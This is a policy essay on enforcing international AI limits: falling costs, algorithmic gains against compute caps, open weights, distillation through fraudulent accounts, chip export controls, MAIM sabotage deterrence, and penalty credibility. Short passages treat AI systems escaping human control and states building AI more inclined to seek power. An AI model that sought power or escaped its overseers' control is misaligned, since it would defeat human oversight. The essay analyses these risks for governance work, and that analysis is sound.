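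A simple version of this shows how quickly it can happen. Let C be the cost of the capability in a given year and N the number of actors who value it at more than C. The regime tolerates access for A of them and spends *e* a year on stopping each of the others. Enforcement outgrows a yearly budget of B when

*e* × (N − A) > B

Suppose the capability costs $1 billion at first and the cost falls by 75% each year. Ten actors want it at the original price, the regime tolerates all ten, and the number who want it doubles every year. Stopping one actor costs $5 million a year, and the enforcement budget is $500 million.

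| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to stop | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $1 billion | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| **1** | $250 million | 20 | 10 | $50 million |
| **2** | $63 million | 40 | 30 | $150 million |
| **3** | $16 million | 80 | 70 | $350 million |
| **4** | $4 million | 160 | 150 | $750 million |

The budget lasts about three and a half years. An export control that doubled the cost of the capability would extend this by six months, because that cost halves every six months. Doubling the budget would add about 11 months. The regime would gain far more from an enforcement method whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. If enforcement still cost $50 million for ten actors but then grew with the square root of their number, the budget would last 6.7 years. Chips that need a licence to run might come close to this, since one licensing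 system can cover thousands of owners, while inspectors have to visit each site.

Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The example also has three conditions: the cost has to fall far enough, many actors have to want the capability at the lower price, and the cost of enforcement has to exceed its budget. Sytsma's two main tools act on the first and the last. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of the capability, and methods that scale well make the enforcement budget last longer. Governments have much less influence over how highly a hostile state or a terrorist group values a weapon.

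Raising the cost changes the decision only for actors near the point where the capability becomes worth buying. A state that thinks superintelligence will decide its survival is far past that point from the start, so raising costs is better suited to keeping AI from small groups than to restraining China or the United States. Sytsma's framework is also deliberately simplified. It explains why controls weaken over time, but it can't be used to predict when a particular control will fail.

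Falling costs also made encryption harder to control. In the mid-twentieth century, encryption required special machines or expensive mainframes, and the American government dominated research on it. Then computers became cheap, academics published their own methods, and by the end of the 1990s export controls on encryption had largely collapsed. This did limited harm because encryption is mainly used for defence, whereas powerful AI could be just as useful for attack.

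### How fast a training limit loses its force

A limit on training compute is set in operations rather than dollars, so cheaper chips do not weaken it directly, but better algorithms do. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today and the limit is 10^24, so the capability needs 100 times as much compute as the rules allow. If better algorithms cut the compute it needs by a factor of *r* every year, developers could train it within the limit after ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

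| Yearly gain in efficiency (*r*) | Years until the capability falls below the limit | Limit needed after two years to keep the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **2.1** | 6.2 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| **3** | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| **6** | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| **16** | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| **60** | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The lowest rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A threefold gain is close to the 2.83-fold gain that the paper cites from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models. The three higher rates show what would happen if progress were faster than either estimate.

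The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. The two sourced figures cover only pretraining and leave out most of what developers do afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Combined with a steady threefold annual gain, one such step would make that year's gain look 30-fold. But reasoning models also cost more to run, and a step of that size may not come every year.

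Efficiency gains also depend on scale. The 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this by removing modern features from a small model and measuring how much extra compute it needed. Together, the features they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100 times.

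Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger models. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the models improved. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times from this switch and a gain of 3,360 times from all sources. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

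*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates algorithmic progress, and its main calculation assumes that an improvement gives the same gain at every scale. If that is wrong, a single yearly rate will be too high for small training runs or too low for large ones. This matters for a restriction because the actors it most needs to keep out may have little compute. For a run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

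The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. In one example, a series of increasingly large transformers all use the same efficient design, which activates only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A limit written today has to withstand improvements on today's methods, and progress since 2012 is a poor guide to those improvements.

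Improvements may also arrive unevenly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 training budgets, switching to transformers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 77. Another gain that large would use up nearly all of a hundredfold margin. A limit could therefore look secure for several years and then become largely ineffective within months, before the parties agree on a response.

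### Lowering the limit

The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but in Sytsma's terms this would increase the number of actors the regime has to stop. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in 4.2 years to keep the same margin. Gundlach and colleagues put the training compute of notable models in 2023 at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so work that was unremarkable then would need special permission or become illegal. Inspectors who began with a few large companies would also have to supervise universities, small firms and ordinary commercial projects.

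If the parties keep the limit unchanged, these researchers can continue their work, but after 4.2 years anyone could also legally train the dangerous system.

A lower limit is also harder to verify. The MIRI draft does not require owners to declare clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only a week to perform 10^22. The parties would therefore have to require owners to declare smaller clusters too, and those are the hardest to find.

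An agreement could lower the limit on a fixed schedule so that the parties don't have to negotiate each change, but the schedule would depend on an accurate forecast. If it assumed a threefold annual gain and the real gain was sixfold, the margin would halve every year and disappear after 6.6 years, which is still much better than the 2.6 years under a fixed limit. If the real gain was only 2.1-fold, the limit would become about another 40% stricter than necessary each year, and parties that wanted to leave would have a legitimate complaint.

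No one can be sure where the limit should start, either. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which a test measures directly and which improves smoothly with compute, from capabilities such as writing working code, which may appear abruptly. A limit on tested capabilities would not weaken as algorithms improved. But inspectors can't test a model until it exists, so they would learn of a dangerous capability only after someone had trained it.

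### Whether restricting research would help

Research restrictions could keep a limit on training compute effective for much longer. If they cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the margin in the example would last 11 years instead of four. The compute limit might itself cause some of this slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest gains appear only in large models, developers who cannot train such models will not discover those gains or benefit from them. Developers might never test a new method at a larger scale if it looks mediocre in a small experiment.

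*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* describes an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds what the available compute can exploit. In the usual model, capability is algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme model, if compute stays at 10 and algorithm quality rises from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100, but it remains at 100 if quality then rises to 1,000. Under that model, even research done by AI could not get around a limit on compute.

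But the same paper offers another explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have ever more compute. If a restriction limited compute, they might look for methods that suit small models instead. A treaty would then redirect research towards the methods that undermine it most, because they would help hidden projects and small groups.

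It isn't clear which explanation is right, because nobody has observed the field without growing compute. Some slowdown seems likely in either case, since researchers would need time to change direction. The restrictions would also have to cover training data as well as algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one improved dataset produced a tenfold gain, although they think most of the datasets compared in that study were within a factor of three of one another. Selecting better training text may require no new theory and very little compute.

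### Open-weight models

Most people who want an AI capability will never have to train a model themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. *CFG's Beyond the binary* points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. In Sytsma's model, an open release would reduce the cost of acquiring a capability in one step to little more than the price of the computers needed to run it.

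Open-weight releases may spread AI faster than cheaper training does. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so a frontier capability becomes publicly available after roughly that long. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to train a given model falls by only 47% in seven months. A group that couldn't afford the original training run probably still couldn't, but it could download a comparable model for free.

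The lag is shorter on some tasks than on others, and a model can match the frontier on popular tests without matching it in dangerous work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that people have adopted the models, but price may explain much of that adoption.

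A ban on publishing models near the frontier would have to bind every organisation that can train one. Few organisations can do this, but a single release would defeat the ban. Developers trailing the leader have commercial reasons to publish, since free models win users away from it, and governments that distrust American suppliers have reasons to welcome those models.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy a model whose weights are unpublished by training its own model on the stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

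*CNAS's Adversarial Distillation (2026)*, by a Washington think tank, explains how a copier can use a stronger model's answers at several stages of training a weaker one. The stronger model can write new training material, reveal its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's work. The copier can concentrate on a particular skill, such as programming. The copier also needs less compute, because the stronger model does part of the work in its owner's data centres. A limit on the copier's own training run would not count those operations.

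One researcher estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS overstates this difference by calling it "orders of magnitude". The actual split was unequal, since MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million exchanges.

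The volume of copying doesn't show how much it helped. CNAS notes that measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied material, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers a large benefit mainly from the effort that competitive companies put into copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such effort is reasonable evidence that distillation is worth what it costs, but it costs little compared with a frontier training run.

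Unlike the spread of open-weight models, distillation depends on the leader's willingness to sell access. The Atlantic Council identifies the underlying problem as controlling who the buyers are. Companies have found this hard. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours.

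A government can order a company to exclude whole groups of customers, but such an order can cut off more people than it targets. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because their safeguards against hacking might have failed. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of such restrictions. They interpret the release as a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

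### What chip export controls have achieved

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a test of whether withholding an input can contain AI. CNAS thinks they have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. On this view, the controls delay China's progress, and its developers rely on copying and smuggling because they have no better option.

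Graylin and Rosenwasser reach the opposite conclusion by looking at the models. After three years of escalating restrictions, they say, the gap had narrowed, and Chinese developers were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They suspect that the controls made matters worse by pushing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its products away.

Both sides may be describing the facts correctly, because a country can be short of chips and still produce good models. If efficiency triples every year, a fivefold deficit in compute equals about 18 months of progress, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months. Copying, smuggling, faster gains in efficiency, or using more of the available compute for training could each explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because a country's share of the world's chips is not a direct measure of the size of its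 largest training run.

Measuring the present gap can't resolve the disagreement, which is about what would have happened without the controls. Even if the gap has stayed the same or narrowed slightly, it might have closed completely if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chip they wanted. But they might also have kept depending on American suppliers, who could have cut them off at a more important moment.

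However, Chinese companies have clearly found ways around the controls. Just Security describes stockpiling, front companies, computing rented in other countries, and data that Chinese companies physically carried to data centres in Southeast Asia. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest restricted product. Some Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being put on American blacklists.

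Washington has also loosened its own rules. In January it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to commercial buyers in China. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China is not putting the AI race ahead of everything else. It may also show that export controls weaken over time, because the longer the United States withholds chips, the more reason China has to make its own, which American rules can't restrict. A later agreement that relied on withholding chips would then be less effective.

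This supports Sytsma's conclusion that such controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Keeping a fivefold advantage in compute for several years is a considerable success for a country that wants to stay ahead, but a much smaller one for a non-proliferation regime if rivals reach the same capability seven months later.

### Guarding the other inputs

Sytsma would use the time to protect the later steps between an AI capability and the harm it can do. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon doesn't supply the materials, equipment or laboratory. These may stay scarce, and so controllable, long after the model becomes cheap. *Foreign Affairs' How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power (2026)* argues that discoveries researchers make with AI will also spread rapidly to rivals, so Washington has only a short time to use them to improve security.

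RAND (2026) describes what this could involve for biological weapons and proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One extends the screening of customers who buy the biological materials needed for a weapon. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to an outbreak. The last two are meant to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

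An attacker has to get past every layer, so several weak safeguards can together stop most attempts. If three safeguards worked independently and each stopped half of all attempts, only one in eight would succeed. Screening might be enough to stop a person working alone. RAND expects a well-funded group or a state programme to find ways around such barriers, and hopes to deter them by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of discovery. Some of the measures will take years to build, and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. They would slow the spread of harm much as export controls slow the spread of models, and would depend on the same kind of international cooperation.

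The approach is weaker where the model needs few other inputs. A cyberattack requires little beyond computers and a network connection, which nobody can make scarce. Against such attacks, Pilz and colleagues put more hope in defence, because the developers with the best models could find and repair weaknesses before others exploited them. That works only if the defenders stay ahead and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs in time.

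If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no later step at which to prevent harm, because the system would not have to buy a pathogen or recruit an accomplice. It would need computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. A developer could create this danger without intending any harm. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare restrictions on uncontrollable models before such models appear, while only a few large developers could build one. Those developers would also have to use that period to learn how to control such a system, because others will eventually be able to build it too.

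## Whether threats of punishment are believed

Controls on chips and other inputs make it harder to break an AI restriction. A penalty leaves the violation possible but tries to make it a bad bargain. It deters a government only if

*d* × *r* × *C* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that the other parties discover the violation, *r* is the chance that they punish it if they do, *C* is the loss the punishment would cause the violator, and *G* is what the violator expects to gain from the violation. All four are the violator's estimates, so a threat can fail to deter even if the other parties intend to carry it out.

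### A severe threat and a likely one

Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and expects an 80% chance of discovery. Its rival threatens to bomb the data centre, which would mean a loss of 100, but the government sees only a 5% chance that the rival would do it. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4, so the government breaks the agreement. If the rival instead threatens to cut off chip sales, which would mean a loss of 15, and the government is 90% sure that it would, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 15 = 10.8, so the government complies.

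The threat to bomb a forbidden AI project is weak because the rival must decide whether to carry it out after it has failed to deter the violator. Suppose the project would do the rival 30 units of harm, and a strike has an even chance of stopping it. The strike would then prevent 15 units of harm on average. If it also carries a 20% risk of a war that would do the rival 100 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 20. The rival does better by not striking, and the violator can work this out. If the project would do 60 units of harm, the strike would prevent 30 on average, and the threat becomes believable. A government that considers AI only moderately dangerous therefore can't credibly threaten a strike that risks war, whatever agreement it has signed.

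### From ending restraint to military strikes

The table gives the main responses to a violation, roughly from the mildest to the most violent. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | How fast it works | Whom it hurts | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ending one's own restraint** | Immediately, if chips and staff are ready | Everyone, through a more dangerous race | Partly, since both sides keep what they learn |
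| **Sanctions and visa bans** | Months to years | The violator's population and the punisher's exporters | Yes |
| **Denial of chips** | Months to years | Chip buyers and chip makers | Yes, unless the violator has built its own industry |
| **Covert sabotage** | Days to months, if agents or hackers already have access | Mainly the AI project | Mostly, since developers keep saved copies |
| **Open cyberattacks on power or cooling** | Hours to days | The data centre's other users, and perhaps its neighbours | Partly |
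| **Military strikes** | Minutes to hours once ordered | Staff and neighbours, and both countries if war follows | No |

The fastest responses are mostly the hardest to undo. Sanctions are easy to lift, but they can be slow or fail. The United Nations Security Council sanctioned Iran several times before Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed its 2006 nuclear test. If a secret AI programme could catch up in about 12 months, as in Gan's main example, sanctions alone would probably work too late. Denying chips has the same weakness, because the violator can keep developing AI quickly with the chips it already owns.

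A penalty also has to end when the violation does, or the violator has less reason to stop. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so a government offered sanctions relief for giving up a banned AI project might doubt that the relief would last.

### The penalties in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI puts these responses into a treaty. A dispute would go through several steps:

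1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the suspected party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The governing council can also order an inspection, and the host then has to open the site within 24 hours.
2. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
3. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and destroying AI hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

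The draft limits the use of force. An attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change the target's regime. The council reviews each action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

The council's need for consensus weakens the threat of punishment, because it lets the United States or China block an inspection or a finding against itself. If China hid a training run, the United States could not get a council decision on penalties. It could still act alone, because the draft allows any member with "credible evidence" to take Protective Actions. Each country would therefore believe the threat only as far as it believed the other was willing to attack a nuclear-armed state.

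The promise not to retaliate is also least reliable when it is most needed. A government under attack will probably deny that it broke the rules, and a state outside the agreement never made the promise. Scher and colleagues reply that states would take such actions anyway, and that clear rules make the threat more effective and harder to misuse. This is a reasonable argument for writing the rules down, but written rules do not make either power more willing to risk war.

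### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter a bid for AI dominance without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked.

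Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the result. In their view, the rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. They believe this deterrence already exists by default between the AI powers, and they expect it to last for years, not decades, while states build up inspections.

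Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, stress that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The argument depends on four premises:

- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
- They can disable it.
- All sides understand which activity will trigger an attack.
- The attacks will not grow into a war.

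### Seeing and disabling a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI developers is easy, and that at most companies one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge the danger with even less information.

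Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state's threat is believable only if that state can already see what it is threatening to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since states can improve their ability to see rivals' projects and to sabotage them. If states still have to make these improvements, however, MAIM is a proposal and not yet the default.

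The second premise is best supported for missiles. No existing defence protects data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and building underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. MIRI doubts that lesser attacks would do more than delay a project, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

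A single similar attack on AI chips would achieve little. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, losing 11% of the chips would slow research by about 6% and stretch an 18-month programme to 19 months. If the attacker destroyed 11% of the remaining chips every month for a year and the developer could not replace them, research would run at half speed. Sabotage therefore has to be repeatable, but a developer will be watching for further attacks after the first.

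Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose the state values success at 100, spends 5 on each attempt, and is stopped by sabotage nine times in ten. Trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it stopped more than 95% of attempts, though a cautious government might give up at a lower rate.

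An additional penalty can deter the attempt. If sabotage works 90% of the time, a further loss of 6 whenever it succeeds is enough. If it works only half the time, the further loss has to exceed 90. MIRI expects sabotage to be unreliable, so it expects MAIM to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI, which are much more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't deter, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and because a rival that carries on despite warnings reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would carry on at all costs. The first part of their reply is a convincing argument that MAIM can slow a rival down, but an undeterred rival would still be racing.

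### The line and the risk of war

Hendrycks and colleagues do not define precisely what should trigger an attack. Their clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that a state waiting for this would be acting at the last possible moment. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years.

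Threats can also be hard to believe because AI systems take over research bit by bit, and no single step may seem serious enough to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the line for retaliation is a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise line for when punishment follows. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But other countries lose little by staying far from that line. AI companies earn money by moving towards a recursion, in which AI develops more capable AI, so they have a reason to find out where the line is. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations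 of chips, which inspectors can count, but this would delay more of the benefits of AI.

To keep sabotage from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on the order of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and develop more cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They favour some attacks because the training failures they cause can look like ordinary faults. This conflicts with their hope that early attacks will warn the rival, since a rival that blames a software bug will not know it has been warned. A rival may also mistake a real bug for sabotage.

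Under MAIM, the most nervous state would also decide whether a project is attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect an attack if any rival considers its risk unacceptable. If five rivals each independently had a 10% chance per year of wrongly reaching that conclusion, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 41% a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that deterrence works only on people who already know about the threat, and that somebody always fails to hear about it.

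Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, and agreed escalation steps are better than improvised ones. But their argument supports MAIM only as an improvement on an uncontrolled race. It doesn't show that MAIM would be safer than a verified restriction, which they themselves hope deterrence will lead to.

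### The suicide-region model

Nuclear deterrence works because a state can still retaliate after a first strike, but a state that loses a race to superintelligence may not be able to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, December 2025) models two states deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence under those conditions.

In the model, V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side, I is the investment needed to deploy first, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the loser. The leader and the follower receive

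Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both formulas contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose V is 20, π is 0.8, D is 100, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing. The leader then gets −14 and the follower gets −20. Each state would rather deploy first, even though it ends up worse off than if neither had deployed.

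Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It begins where leading becomes better than following and ends where deployment is worth its risk.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Leading beats following if the prize is above | Deployment is worth the risk if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| **1,000** | 12.5 | 262.5 |

A worse catastrophe makes the region larger but does not delay deployment. In Tan's version of a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that waits survives and gets about 0. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 37.5, and that threshold rises as war becomes more damaging.

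The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits, which Tan openly treats as the default rather than as a choice that anyone could deter. If both states could wait, each would get 0, and neither would give that up for −14. Inside the suicide region, then, a state needs only convincing evidence that its rival is waiting in order to wait too, as in the stag hunt. A penalty becomes necessary when the prize is above 37.5. If the prize is 50, deploying against a rival that waits is worth 10, but that gain would disappear if the rival could disable the project before deployment more than half the time. Sufficiently reliable sabotage could therefore replace the missing second strike.

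The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whichever state deploys. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on it. If the rival would deploy later, when the risk of catastrophe had fallen from 20% to 10%, the expected loss from following would be 10 instead of 20. Following would then be better than leading, even though the rival would win. A state that thinks its rival is careless has more reason to deploy first. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the prize needed to justify deploying first falls from 12.5 to zero.

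A Lowy Institute policy article on the model concludes that governments should give up the "comforting delusion" that deterrence will save them. The model does not fully support that conclusion, because it leaves out sabotage before deployment.

Tan proposes a penalty that avoids the credibility problem. The developer pays a deposit in advance and loses it by deploying AI without an independent safety certificate, so nobody has to decide later whether to punish. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of the catastrophe, or 200 in the example, and accepts that no state or company could pay that much. But the formula is for a deposit that the developer loses only if the AI proves unsafe. If the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text proposes, 40 is enough. Two superpowers would still need a third party to hold the money, one that neither could coerce.

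### How punishment can undermine an agreement

A very credible threat of force can drive honest members out of an agreement, because severe penalties make false accusations more harmful. Suppose a state that complies has a 5% chance each year of being wrongly accused. If a strike that does it 100 units of harm is certain to follow, it loses an average of 5 units a year by being a member. If the penalty is instead the loss of chip imports from the earlier example, the average loss is about 0.7 units.

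Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, after Iraq obstructed inspectors, as a precedent for enforcement. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by then, so the bombing is also a precedent for punishing a state that looked guiltier than it was.

The threat of punishment can also encourage a state to act first. Tan notes that inspections might calm a race for years, then lead the laggard to rush to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence when it learns that its rival is almost finished. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or copying the leader.

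Scher and colleagues mention a nonviolent option in which the United States and China each install switches that could permanently shut down the other's AI chips. But a state that disabled its rival's chips before the rival could respond would also win the race.

Some states would try to protect or hide their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. But they also want AI companies to improve their security so that terrorists can't steal their models. Security that stops thieves would probably stop many foreign saboteurs too, and a rival that couldn't sabotage a project secretly could only attack it openly. Developers might also spread their chips over many small sites, which are harder to bomb and inspect.

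A long stand-off could affect the AI systems themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states under mutual threat would want AI that strongly favours its own side and polices the other. They fear this could make such systems more likely to seek power and escape human control.

Penalties cause resentment when the strongest states are exempt. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could veto findings against themselves, while a country that never joined could face military strikes for research it never promised to avoid. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion, and that sabotage is self-defence. Their answer is good when the target is a superpower racing for control of the world, but less satisfactory when the target is a small country that has broken rules set by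 the United States and China.

The draft encourages members to help find secret projects outside the agreement but does not oblige them to, so a government that resents the rules as unjust may withhold intelligence. It may also tolerate chip smuggling. Alienating the Netherlands or Taiwan would be especially damaging, because enforcement depends on their control of chip-making machines and advanced chips.

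## When enforcement itself needs powerful AI

Enforcing an agreement requires detecting violations, and AI may become the best tool for that. To find one secret training run, a government may have to search more satellite images, chip sales, electricity records and intercepted messages than any human staff could review. If the agreement forbids the AI that can do this well, the parties have to exempt someone from the ban.

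The resulting dilemma has four steps:

1. Enforcement needs AI near or above the limit, whether to find hidden projects, to read inspection data, or to stop an illicit AI system that already exists.
2. Whoever runs that AI has a shorter path to breakout, because it already has much of what a cheat would have to build in secret.
3. The other parties know this, or believe it.
4. The enforcer therefore has a reason to break the agreement, and the others have a reason to hedge, for example by hiding chips or keeping a research team ready.

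Hedging by hiding a reserve of chips then makes the problem worse. The reserve is itself a violation, so the enforcer has more to look for and a better argument for stronger tools.

The dilemma is sharpest under a mutual pause, because the exemption would create an inequality that the pause was meant to prevent. Under non-proliferation, the leader has AI above the limit anyway, so the temptation exists even if enforcement doesn't require such AI.

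### How much AI the enforcer needs

Nuclear inspectors have done well with people, cameras and fairly simple sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) looks at the strongest system of each kind: the strictest inspections of civilian nuclear sites, the later missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and a network of about 300 stations that detect nuclear tests. None has had a known major failure. States are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. Some weaker predecessors missed major violations. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

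AI already helps with enforcement, mostly through narrow tools that are built for one kind of task and could not do AI research. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes software that tells earthquakes from nuclear tests, and pattern recognition that intelligence agencies use to find illicit purchases in trade and shipping data. Image analysis has shown early promise, but it still performs poorly when a state disguises a site.

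The same seems to be true of finding data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as a way to check data-centre growth without relying on what companies publish. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. It estimates that verifying rules on work in data centres would take a few years of serious effort and new devices built only for verification.

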